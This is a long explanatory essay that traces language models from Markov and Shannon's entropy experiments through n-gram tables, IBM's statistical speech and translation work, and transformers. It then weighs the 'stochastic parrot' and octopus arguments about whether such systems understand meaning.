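# Do Statistical and Symbolic Descriptions Explain What Modern AI Systems Do?

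## From Shannon's experiments with text to today's AI systems

People describe modern AI systems as statistical models of text, next-token predictors, parrots or manipulators of symbols. They disagree about whether these descriptions explain what the systems do or leave most of it out. "Statistical model" and "symbol manipulator" both began as plain descriptions of machines whose engineers could read how they worked line by line.

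This history centers on the language model, a system that assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which a good model puts the highest probability on "be". ChatGPT and its competitors are language models that companies have trained further to hold conversations and carry out tasks.

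This way of treating text is older than the electronic computer. In 1906 the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov extended probability theory to chains of events in which the chance of each event depends on the one before it. In 1913 he applied the theory to the letters of Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin*. Xiaochang Li's history of language processing, *Divination Engines* (2026), traces a line from Markov's letter counts through Claude Shannon's work to the chatbot.

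### Text as a random process

Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wanted to know how much capacity a telegraph or telephone line needs. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), he granted that messages often have meaning but wrote that "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". A line has to carry whatever message the sender chooses, so the engineer needs to know only the set of possible messages and how probable each one is.

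He therefore treated the source of a message as a random process that emits one symbol after another, each with a probability that may depend on the symbols before it. One of his example sources uses three letters, A, B and C. After an A, it emits B four times in five and C one time in five. After a B, it emits A or B with equal probability. After a C, it emits A five times in ten, B four times in ten and C one time in ten. These probabilities define the source completely, and anyone with a table of random digits can use them to produce its messages. Shannon treated written English as a far more complicated source of the same kind.

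To say how much information a source produces, he needed a measure of the uncertainty about its next symbol. He listed three properties that a reasonable measure should have. It should vary continuously with the probabilities, it should grow with the number of equally likely options, and if someone breaks one choice into two successive ones, the total should come out the same. He then proved that, apart from the choice of unit, only one formula has all three:

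H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of symbol i, and the sum runs over all the symbols. Shannon named H the entropy. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Another of his toy sources has five letters, A to E. If all five are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits per letter. If A has probability 0.4, C and D have 0.2 each, and B and E have 0.1 each, the entropy falls to 2.12 bits, because someone who always guesses A will be right more often. A more predictable source needs less line capacity. Telegraphers had been exploiting this for a century by giving E, the most common letter in English, the shortest code, a single dot.

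In the best-known part of the work, Shannon applied the idea to English by writing out samples from increasingly rich random processes, using 26 letters and a space. When all 27 symbols were equally likely, the result was gibberish such as "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". When each letter depended on the two before it, the output included pronounceable non-words such as "grocid" and "pondenome". He then drew whole words independently at their normal frequencies, which produced "representing and speedily is an good apt or come can". When each word depended on the one before it, the passage began "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer".

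Shannon produced the later samples without a table of probabilities. He opened a book at random and wrote down a letter. Then he opened it at another page, read until he found that letter again, and wrote down the letter that followed it. He turned to a third page to look for the new letter, and continued in this way. He used much the same method with words to produce the passage of linked words. The book took the place of the table, and each look-up was a random draw from it. Shannon noticed that his samples were coherent over about twice the range the process took into account. He would have liked to go further, but the labour, he wrote, "becomes enormous at the next stage".

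A chatbot in 2026 generates text by the same loop, but with a neural network in place of the book. It draws a next token given the text so far, adds it to the end, and repeats.

### A person as the measuring instrument

Shannon's letter tables stopped at groups of three, but English has regularities that extend over longer stretches. His entropy figure fell from 4.70 bits per letter for 26 equally likely letters to 4.14 using letter frequencies, 3.56 using pairs and about 3.3 using triples. For stretches of eight letters he estimated 2.3 bits per letter, about half the maximum, which means that roughly half of what an English writer writes follows from the structure of the language.

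In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon used a human reader to capture longer-range structure. He argued that anyone who speaks a language has enormous implicit knowledge of its statistics through familiarity with its words, idioms, clichés and grammar. His subject read a text up to some point, then guessed the next letter until he or she got it right. In one run of 102 symbols, the first guess was right 79 times and the second 8 times, and only 8 symbols took more than five guesses. In a run that allowed one guess per letter, most errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the line of thought could still go in different directions.

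The step from guesses to bits is ingenious. Replace each letter of the text by the number of guesses it took, and the text turns into a string that consists mostly of 1s. The replacement loses nothing, since an identical twin of the subject, who guessed in exactly the same way, could turn the numbers back into letters. The string of numbers therefore carries the same information as the text, and its lopsided frequencies limit how high the entropy can be. If qᵢ is the share of letters that took i guesses, the limits are:

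Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ entropy per letter ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

The right-hand side is the entropy formula applied to the guess numbers. For the left-hand side, Shannon divided the frequencies into blocks of equally likely letters, where a block of i letters has an entropy of log₂ i bits. He showed that the true entropy cannot be lower than the entropy of the blocks.

Shannon drew his main samples from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. When the subject knew the preceding 100 letters, the first guess at the next letter was right 80 times in 100, and Shannon calculated that the entropy of English was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. By this measure, English is about three-quarters predictable.

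Shannon's range is less certain than its fame suggests. He warned of considerable sampling error, and he had proved the lower limit only for an ideal predictor, which no human is. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii point out in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* that he used a single subject, so they repeated the experiment with crowd workers. The method is also flawed because a guess shows which letter the subject thinks is most likely, but not how likely. Cover and King (1978) observed in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* that the two limits will generally never converge on the true value, however long the experiment runs. They had subjects bet on the next letter instead, because the size of a bet indicates how likely the subject thinks that letter is.

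Machines' scores for predicting text reached the human range in the 1990s. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* cites a 1996 statistical model that scored 1.22 bits per character after training on hundreds of megabytes of text. The comparison is loose because different texts have different entropies, and the human benchmark is less reliable than the model's score.

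### Counting words

The statistical models of those decades were mostly n-gram models, which mechanise Shannon's book. The engineer fixes a number n, typically three, counts every run of three words in a body of text, and divides:

P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = count(w₁ w₂ w₃) / count(w₁ w₂)

Suppose "on an" occurs 1,000 times in the text and "on an English" 3 times. The model then gives "English" a probability of 0.003 after "on an". Training consists only of counting, and any probability the model produces can be traced to the counts behind it. "A statistical model of text" is a complete description of this kind of machine.

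A model that estimates word probabilities by counting three-word sequences will miss many ordinary ones, even with a large training text. In the early 1990s, speech researchers ran tests with a standard vocabulary of 20,000 words, which allows 20,000³, or 8 trillion, three-word sequences. A training text of 100 million words contains at most 100 million of these, or one in 80,000. Most of the rest are gibberish, but a great many are ordinary English that happens not to appear in the text, and the formula gives them all a probability of zero. Since the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, one missing sequence gives the whole sentence a probability of zero.

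Engineers had two standard remedies. Smoothing takes a little probability from sequences that occur in the text and spreads it over those that do not. Back-off uses the two-word count when the three-word count is missing, and the one-word count when the two-word count is missing too. Both work tolerably, and both are needed because the table is mostly empty. In addition, more than 2 percent of the running words in new text typically fell outside the 20,000-word vocabulary.

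With a longer window, even more of the possible sequences never appear in the text (there are 160 quadrillion possible four-word sequences), while a short window leaves out words that matter for the prediction. Millière and Buckner give the opening "The keys to the cabinet" as an example of how researchers test modern models. The next word should be "are", because the subject is "keys", but a three-word model uses only "the cabinet" and will favour "is".

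In 1957, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that grammaticality is something other than frequency, so counting more text would not capture it. His sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but meaningless, and the same words in reverse order are not even grammatical. Yet a statistical model of the time, he argued, might rank both as equally far from English. Millière and Buckner recount that for decades afterwards, many linguists held that only formal rules could describe what a speaker knows, and that no learner could acquire those rules from data alone.

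### Explicit rules, and IBM's turn away from them

Shannon also co-wrote the founding document of the rival programme. In August 1955 he, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester proposed a summer research project at Dartmouth College, introducing the term "artificial intelligence". Historians have become wary of treating the resulting 1956 meeting as the birth of the field; *An introduction to the history of AI* counts it among the "conventional origin myths". The best-known research from that circle tried to write intelligence down as explicit rules. A program stores facts as discrete symbols and derives new facts by rules that depend only on the form of the symbols, much as a schoolchild can solve for x without asking what x stands for. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon later formally defined such a machine as a "physical symbol system". For language, experts would write a dictionary,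 a grammar and rules for meaning, and the machine would apply them.

The two approaches competed in speech recognition. According to *Between Signal and Symbol* (2019), J. R. Pierce, an executive director at Bell Laboratories, attacked the whole field in 1969 as an "artful deceit" and insisted that machines would recognise speech only once they had a native speaker's linguistic expertise. The US Department of Defense took a similar view. From 1971 it funded a Speech Understanding Research programme in which systems with hand-written rules for word forms, syntax and meaning rose to prominence, as Green (2026) relates in a review of Li's book. At about the same time, IBM set up its own speech group, which worked in relative isolation and returned to Shannon's ideas.

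IBM's researchers treated the problem as one of communication over a noisy channel. Someone has a sentence in mind, the sentence passes through a process that garbles it (the speaker's mouth, the room, the microphone), and the machine has to recover the original. Call the recorded sound A and a candidate sentence W. By Bayes' rule, the most probable sentence given the sound is the W that makes this product largest:

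P(W) × P(A | W)

The first factor is the probability that anyone would say W at all, which the language model supplies. The second is the probability that a person saying W would produce the sound A. "I read the mail" and "I read the male" sound identical, so only the first factor can distinguish them. Brown, Mercer and colleagues in the IBM group explained that a system needs a language model because, to recover a garbled string of English, it must estimate how probable any given string was in the first place.

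The group estimated both factors from recorded speech and text. For the sounds they used hidden Markov models, which are Markov chains whose states engineers cannot observe directly and must infer from the outputs. The group did not have to program in what a vowel is or how a tongue moves. Frederick Jelinek, who directed the group, compared the method to an aeroplane, which flies without flapping its wings. He also became notorious for crediting the group's success to firing the linguists.

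Such a system did need text, and in the 1970s hardly any was machine-readable. IBM had some as a by-product of a federal antitrust case that it fought between 1969 and 1982. According to Li's essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, *History Can Help Us Chart AI's Future*, the company filled a warehouse with keypunch operators who typed over 100,000 pages of witness testimony onto punched cards for its defense. The speech group turned the testimony into a training text of around 100 million words, then unprecedented in size.

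Green reports Li's argument that IBM adopted statistical methods before the large amounts of data they required existed, and that these methods then created the demand for data. IBM chose them partly because it sold computers and had an interest in problems that needed powerful ones. "There's no data like more data" became the watchword of the field.

Applying statistics to translation was a bolder step. *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990) begins by acknowledging the mathematician Warren Weaver's 1949 suggestion that statistics and information theory might solve the problem. None of the researchers on the project, which IBM named Candide, spoke French. Their method treats a French sentence as an English sentence that a noisy channel has garbled, and tries to recover the English. The channel model comes from texts that exist in both languages,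 and the language model comes from English alone.

Many computational linguists found statistical translation far harder to accept than statistical speech recognition. Speech recognition could be seen as signal processing, but translation seemed to depend on meaning, and they did not expect a machine with no representation of meaning to manage it. Wilks (1994) saw IBM's method as a continuation of Weaver's old idea that a foreign language is a code to crack. But he wrote that he had never believed the critics' best-known arguments against statistical methods, which came from Chomsky.

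Within about a decade, statistical methods had taken over the study of language by computer. Moore, in *There's No Data Like More Data*, gives the practitioner's explanation that systems trained on large bodies of speech and text readily outperformed those built on phonetic or linguistic knowledge. Green reports a more sceptical explanation from Li's book. The Department of Defense had introduced a shared method of evaluation, in which every team ran its system on the same task and received a score, and this method worked best for testing statistical systems. Both explanations can be true. Counting wrongly recognised words is a fair test of which system recognises words better, but it doesn't test which system embodies a better account of language. After the 1990s, far fewer people in the field were trying to find that out.

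### The web and the data centre

The internet carried the method much further than punched cards could have. Its basic protocols, TCP/IP for exchanging packets of data between computers and HTTP for exchanging web pages, were open standards. Because anyone could build on them, as Communications of the ACM's *What Past Computing Breakthroughs Teach Us About AI* notes, use of the network grew quickly, and the quantity of data online grew with it. Every page that people typed for others to read was also machine-readable text. By 2003 Google's index held more than 3 billion pages, and speech researchers were searching it for common spoken phrases, such as "I never thought I would", and collecting the conversational pages that came back.

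Storage became cheap enough to keep all this text, but no single computer could count it, so the work was divided among many machines. Each machine counts the word sequences in its own share of the text. A second group of machines then adds up the partial counts, with all the counts for a given sequence going to the same machine. Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google used a system of this sort in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007). They trained on up to 2 trillion tokens and obtained tables of up to 300 billion n-grams. Instead of careful smoothing, they tried a rule so crude that they named it "Stupid Backoff". If a sequence is missing, the rule takes the score of the next shorter one and multiplies it by a constant. As the training text grew, this rule came close to the best smoothing method then available.

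Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, also at Google, generalized from such results in 2009, writing that "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models" (quoted in Li's essay). Chelba, Xu and colleagues (2013) brought this approach back to speech in *Large Scale Distributed Acoustic Modeling With Back-off N-grams*, applying distributed n-gram techniques to the sounds themselves. More text had already improved the language model in Google's voice search.

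The phrase "large language model" originally meant an enormous table of counts. Some of what people now say about language models fits those tables better than it fits today's models.

### From counts to networks

Neural networks succeeded tables of word counts. A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights. In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed that such a network could handle word sequences for which the table had no entry. Their network first converts each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and then computes the probability of the next word from the embeddings instead of looking it up in a table. If training has given "cat" and "dog" similar embeddings, a training text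 containing "the cat slept" also raises the probability of "the dog slept", even if that sentence never appears in the training text.

The network outputs one score for every token in the vocabulary. It then raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. This gives probabilities that add up to 1 and are never zero.

Training requires a measure of how bad each prediction was, called the loss. For a language model, the loss is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. (Programmers usually use natural logarithms, which only changes the unit.) If the network gave the right token a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.32 bits. If it gave the right token a probability of 1 in 50,000, the same as guessing blindly from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the loss is 15.6 bits. The average over those two tokens is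 7.97 bits. The IBM group had used an equivalent measure, perplexity, which *Class-Based n-gram Models of Natural Language* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1992) defines as the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the probabilities. The perplexity in this example is 250, which means the network did as well as someone choosing blindly among 250 equally likely tokens each time.

After each batch of text, an algorithm calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. The push on the right token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. This difference is 0.2 in the first case and almost exactly 1 in the second, so the tokens the model predicted badly account for most of the change.

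There is a floor under this process, and it is Shannon's entropy. If text has true next-token probabilities p and the model assigns probabilities q, the average loss is:

−Σ p log₂ q = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the text. D(p‖q) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. No model can lower H(p), so training can reduce the loss only by reducing D(p‖q). The same loss, averaged over text the model has not seen, gives an upper limit on the entropy of English, which Shannon was trying to estimate in his experiment with a biography of Jefferson.

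Early neural models still worked with a short window of words or passed information along the text one word at a time. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use. Its main innovation is attention, in which each layer updates a token's list of numbers by mixing in information from other tokens, in proportions that depend on the context. A model that generates text draws only on earlier tokens.

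Millière and Buckner illustrate this with the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy". To process "it", an attention head (one of many that work in parallel in a layer) scores each earlier token on how well it matches what the head picks out, then converts the scores into shares in the same way as the output layer does. Suppose only three tokens counted, and that "class" scored 2 while "student" and "chose" scored 0. Then "class" would supply about 79 percent of what flows into "it", and the other two would split the remaining 21 percent equally. The scores do not depend on distance in the sentence, so "keys" can influence the verb after "cabinet" as directly as "cabinet" can. Training alone determines what each head picks out, and heads can come to track subject-verb agreement or what a pronoun refers to without engineers programming them to.

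A language model could not store a table of next-token probabilities for every possible context. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10 to the power of 4,699 possible contexts of 1,000 tokens, and current models accept much longer ones. Almost every long prompt is therefore new, but the network still computes a probability for each possible next token from a fixed set of weights.

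### Pretraining, post-training and agents

Developers now train these networks in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the transformer learns to predict the next token in a body of text and code that often runs to trillions of words. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was the first model trained this way to attract wide attention. Pretraining alone produces what Millière and Buckner call "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". If someone types in a question, it may respond with an answer or with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

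Post-training turns the completion engine into an assistant. It usually begins by training the network on a curated set of prompts and good responses, using the same token-prediction loss as before. Next, people rank alternative responses to the same prompt by qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Developers commonly train a second network to predict these rankings, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher with the second network. This adjustment is reinforcement learning, in which a system's outputs receive rewards and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely.

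In the mid-2020s, developers added a further training stage in which a program, rather than a human judge, determines the reward. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published one such method in January 2025 with its model R1. The model writes out its working and a final answer to a mathematics problem, and a program checks the answer. For programming problems, the checker runs the code on test cases. A correct answer raises the probability of the whole sequence of tokens that led to it. The model has no text to match at this stage, so a line of reasoning that no human has ever written down earns full reward if its final answer is correct.

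AI agents in 2026 run a model in a loop. Developers give the model a format for commands, such as "search for this" or "run this file". When the model produces a command, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. An agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times while repairing a program or researching a question. At every step the network still outputs a probability for each token in a vocabulary, as Bengio's did, but the text it continues now includes the results of its commands as well as its own output.

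### What the objective fixes

Today's AI systems descend from Shannon's work. In pretraining, developers adjust a model to reduce exactly the quantity he used to measure a language, which is the uncertainty about the next symbol given the ones before it. Later stages of training reward approval and correct answers, so "trained to predict the next token" describes the largest part of a modern system's training, but not all of it.

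Li draws a further conclusion from the same history. In Issues in Science and Technology, she writes that large language models "gauge only how likely it is for a sequence of text to appear", and she traces this limitation to IBM's deliberate decision to leave out any model of what the words are about. This is an accurate account of the n-gram table, which contains only counts. The inference is weaker for a neural network. Its designers also left out an explanatory model, but that does not establish what training has put into its billions of weights. Most of Li's history concerns the methods that neural networks replaced.

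Shannon's own experiment best illustrates the gap between measuring a prediction and explaining how it was made. One of his test passages describes a reading lamp on a desk that sheds its glow on polished wood. The subject had to predict each next character, and the result was measured in bits. Knowing about lamps and desks, and not only letter frequencies, must have helped. Similarly, a table of six-word sequences that happens to contain the phrase, a human reader and a transformer can all assign a probability of 0.8 to "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". If the next word is "are", each incurs the same loss of 0.32 bits, whether the prediction came from a stored count, a rule of grammar or something that has no name yet.

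## The case for calling them statistical models of text

Nobody disputes that today's AI systems compute probabilities over tokens. People who call them statistical models of text usually make the stronger claim that learning to predict text could never have taught the systems what the text is about. The most careful argument for this is in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a 2020 paper by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Researchers and journalists were then writing that language models such as Google's BERT "understand" or "comprehend" language. Bender and Koller replied that a system trained only on text has no way to learn meaning, however much text it gets.

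### From form to meaning

The argument starts from definitions. Form is any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, pixels or the movements of a speaker's mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, which Bender and Koller identify as the speaker's communicative intent:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions and I is the set of intents. A pair (e, i) belongs to M if people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding e means recovering i from it. For example, someone who says "Open the window!" wants a real window opened, and a listener who understands the sentence recovers that intent.

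Another relation, C, pairs each expression with its standing meaning, which stays constant from one use to the next. The listener starts from the standing meaning and uses what she knows about the speaker and the situation to work out the speaker's intent. For example, a photographer who asks someone to "do a Napoleon" wants a hand inside the coat flap, which the listener cannot know from the standing meaning of "Napoleon" alone. Bender and Koller do not specify what standing meanings are, only that each must have an interpretation, such as a way to test whether it is true in a model of the world. C therefore also connects language to something outside it.

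A language model's training data contain expressions but neither intents nor standing meanings, and more text would not supply them. Suppose the inhabitants of another planet write exactly the same texts as people on Earth, but every word stands for something different, in such a way that the same sentences are true. Models trained on the two planets' texts would receive the same data and could end up with the same weights and loss. Nothing in either model would tie "coconut" to Earth's coconuts rather than to whatever the word stands for on the other planet.

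Bender and Koller's conclusion is narrower than many people who cite it think. They use "language model" to mean any system trained only to predict strings of text. Their argument applies to such systems regardless of network design or the amount of text, but they agree that a system also trained on photographs or records of human interaction could learn some meaning.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. He knows no English and cannot see the islands, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns. He learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy and notices which words appear in similar contexts. One day he feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

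Small talk goes well, because it serves a social purpose and only has to hang together. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends building instructions and asks for suggestions. O has never come across a coconut or a rope. He replies "Cool idea, great job!", since B often said that when A wrote about ropes and nails, and A may well accept the answer. Finally a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for a way to make a weapon. O cannot help. This is where A would find him out, Bender and Koller write, if the bear did not eat her first. (They also put A's question to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, whose answer was no use either.)

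In lecture slides, Bender (2025) restates the point that an intelligent learner with access only to form learns only patterns in form. Since then, the dispute has largely been about how much those patterns contain.

Bender and Koller use the story to support a claim about meaning and a prediction about behaviour. If understanding means connecting words with things outside language, then O does not understand, and no display of skill could show otherwise. The prediction is that O will fail when the bear comes. They write that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", because people constantly form new intents and O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This is a good objection to an octopus that works from a list of old replies. But the octopus in the story also generalises from one word to another, and a neural network computes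 probabilities for texts that nobody has written before, so such a system might answer new messages without memorising every reply or knowing what a coconut is.

In Bender and Koller's discussion of translation, the claim about meaning can hold even if the prediction fails. Some researchers had trained translation systems on separate texts in two languages, without translated pairs. Bender and Koller conceded that if such systems became as accurate as those trained on translated pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they added that accurate translation may not require understanding. This position is consistent, though anyone can say the same about any task that a language model does well.

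### Programs, photographs and children

The programming language Java is a cleaner case because the meaning of its programs hardly depends on context. Bender and Koller take the meaning of a Java program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. Suppose a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but on no examples of what a program does with an input. They argue that the model could not learn from this data how to execute a program.

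Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify the output code should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner equipped to interpret such tests would have partial grounding, meaning some connection between symbols and what they stand for. Developers now provide much more grounding in post-training by rewarding a model for code that passes its tests. By their 2020 definition of what a Java program means, a model trained this way has had access to more than form.

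The matching case for English is a model trained on text and a large collection of photographs, with no captions or anything else to connect the two. If asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping, the model would have no basis for an answer.

Bender and Koller also dispute the common claim that children learn a language just by hearing it. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants in English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds in brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. These findings show how much children depend on other people to learn language. They are weaker evidence about whether language can be learned from words alone, since television also shows pictures. They also leave open whether a very different learner with vastly more text could learn without interaction.

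Experiments at the time gave grounds for suspicion. BERT had scored surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but its score fell to chance when Niven and Kao (2019) added altered copies of the test items, with one part negated, so that individual words no longer gave the answer away. McCoy and colleagues (2019) found that BERT relied heavily on shared words when judging whether one sentence follows from another. This would lead it to infer "the judge thanked the lawyer" from "the judge was thanked by the lawyer". On sentences chosen to defeat this shortcut, it scored well below chance. These results concern one model from 2018, but they show that a high score can come from something much simpler than understanding.

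### Reference without contact, and meaning without reference

Bender and Koller's conclusion depends on their definition of meaning, and critics have attacked it from two sides.

Some accept that words need a connection to things in the world but deny that the speaker has to make it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because others in his community could tell them apart. Nobody alive has met Aristotle, yet his name still refers to him because each generation learned it from the one before. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this tradition to language models. They argue that a word refers to a thing when the right kind of history connects the two, whatever the speaker believes, has experienced or can do. A model's "elm" comes from texts by people who were referring to elms. An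 ant whose track in the sand happens to spell "elm" has no such history. On this view, the octopus could refer to coconuts even if it could not pick one out of a pile.

A defender of the 2020 argument can answer from within the same tradition. Saul Kripke, who developed the idea of chains of use, added the condition that whoever takes over a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person he heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has broken the chain. The sceptics doubt that language models have intentions of this kind. Bender and Koller also define understanding as recovering what a speaker intends, and inherited reference alone does not provide that. It does not provide any skill either, since Putnam could use the word "elm" to refer to elms but could not have found one in a wood.

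Critics on the other side deny that reference is what matters for meaning. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Piantadosi and Hill draw on conceptual role semantics, a theory on which a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. Their evidence, as Millière and Buckner explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), is geometrical. If we treat each word's embedding as a point in space, the distances between points tend to agree with people's judgments of how similar the words are. The theory is compatible with the imaginary planet, whose inhabitants use "coconut" for something else, because the relations among their words match those on Earth. For Piantadosi and Hill, those relations make up the core of meaning.

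Bender and Koller had already dismissed similarity of meaning as only a weak reflection of meaning. Millière and Buckner object more precisely that conceptual role theories have traditionally also required sensitivity to inference and to the way concepts combine. Someone who grasps the concept of murder must be able to conclude from "she murdered him" that he is dead, and the closeness of "murder" to "kill" is not enough to show that ability. Researchers can test whether a model that has seen only text makes such inferences.

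*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even a theory of meaning based on inference needs points of contact with the world. For example, people say "this is a cat" when they see one, and they act on what others tell them about cats. A model that has only predicted text has no such contact, though one with a camera or control of a computer has some.

*Language Models Model Language* (2025) rejects the demand for grounding as a requirement of particular linguistic theories. It follows the linguist Witold Mańczak, who held that a language is the totality of its texts and that frequency organises it. The paper agrees with Bender and Koller that the systems model only language, but denies that there was anything else to learn.

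*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2022 survey in which researchers split about evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language. They disagree partly about what "understand" should mean, which no experiment on a model will settle.

### The parrot and its readers

The argument became famous through the phrase "stochastic parrot", from the 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. The paper deals largely with the costs and risks of ever larger models, and discusses the parrot only in a short passage. It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities ("stochastic" means random) and without reference to meaning.

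The description fits Shannon's procedure with the book exactly, but it fits a neural network, which stores no sequences, less well.

According to the same passage, a model's text is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026), who has gone through the passage sentence by sentence, broadly accepts it. He finds the claim about the reader the hardest to accept, because companies adjust their models to what human raters prefer, and so to a reader they imagine. Unlike the claim about intent, the claim about the world concerns what is inside the network, so researchers can check whether it contains a model of some part of the world.

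The passage then describes how people constantly guess what the other person in a conversation knows and wants, and use those guesses to interpret the words. They do the same with text from a machine, so they supply part of the coherence they find in it. This is why A accepts the octopus's reply, "Cool idea, great job!" She assumes that whoever sends English sentences means something by them, and she supplies the meaning herself.

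This point is central to Bender's public work. In *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), an interview with the Spanish newspaper El Español, she blames companies for encouraging the illusion, for instance by having chatbots use "I" and display the moving dots that show someone is typing in a messaging app. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) urge journalists and researchers to avoid words such as "think" and "reasoning" for what they call "probabilistic automation systems".

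The point about readers is the best-supported part of the case, and it does not depend on any theory of meaning. People became attached to ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from 1966, even when they knew it was a program. An impression of understanding is therefore poor evidence of understanding, though it isn't always wrong, since people read letters from friends with the same habits and are usually right.

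### What two of the authors say now

Two of the paper's four authors published clarifications in 2026. In March, Margaret Mitchell, who had signed the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", wrote in *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot* that "stochastic parrot" refers to language models, not whole AI systems. A chatbot that searches the web or runs code is therefore more than a stochastic parrot, even if it contains one.

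The boundary is not always easy to draw. A search tool is separate software, but post-training changes the weights of the language model itself. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that the parrot metaphor no longer fits models that write out their working, because unlike parrots they gain information from their own output. A model multiplying 17 by 24 can write down 340 and 68, then add them to get 408.

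In her May 2026 post, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender writes that the phrase is a description, not an argument or an empirical hypothesis. She also grants that models trained on images and text meet the 2020 definition of understanding, though only thinly. This concession matters because many leading models now take in images as well as text. It shifts the disagreement from whether such systems connect words to things at all to how much that connection amounts to.

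Bender's account of the phrase does not fit all the ways she and others have used it. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) quotes Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna as writing that the systems "only manipulate the form of language". The word "only" makes this a claim that the systems do nothing else, and evidence can count against that claim. In *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, David Manheim complains that the critique is refuted on some readings but still valid on others, and that it persists because nobody defined it clearly.

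### A technology for using what other people know

One version of the position, from social science, makes no claims about meaning. In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (Science, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that large models belong with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and that it is a mistake to think of the models primarily as intelligent agents. All of these technologies let people use information that others have accumulated. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into a single number and loses most of the detail. A large model likewise condenses an enormous body of text and images into a form that people can query.

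This comparison explains why the systems can talk about so many subjects and why they reproduce the prejudices of the people who wrote the texts. It also raises questions that people debating understanding overlook, such as who gains and who loses when a company controls the summary. However, it reveals little about the systems' limits. Markets produce results that none of their participants planned, so belonging to this class does not restrict a system to repeating what people have already written.

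### What a description can explain

If "stochastic parrot" is a description and not a hypothesis, it can still be useful. It can discourage readers from inferring intent from fluent text. It also helps explain why a language model can state a falsehood as smoothly as a truth, because the pretraining loss measures the probability the model assigns to a text, not whether the text is true.

Describing a model as statistical does not explain its particular answers. When a model answers one question correctly and the next one wrongly, "it produced a probable continuation" is true of both answers. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring from a model's training task that it does nothing beyond predicting text.

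An explanation of particular cases has to rule something out, so *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) turns the phrase into a claim that could be false. This "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis" is that token co-occurrence statistics, surface patterns of syntax and similar symbolic patterns ultimately explain a model's behaviour. The paper tests it with tasks that resemble invented languages, where an account based on meaning predicts which way a model's answers should shift. The hypothesis is the paper's, not Bender's, and it still needs a limit on what counts as a "similar" pattern, because no result could refute it if any regularity in text qualifies, including the whole of grammar.

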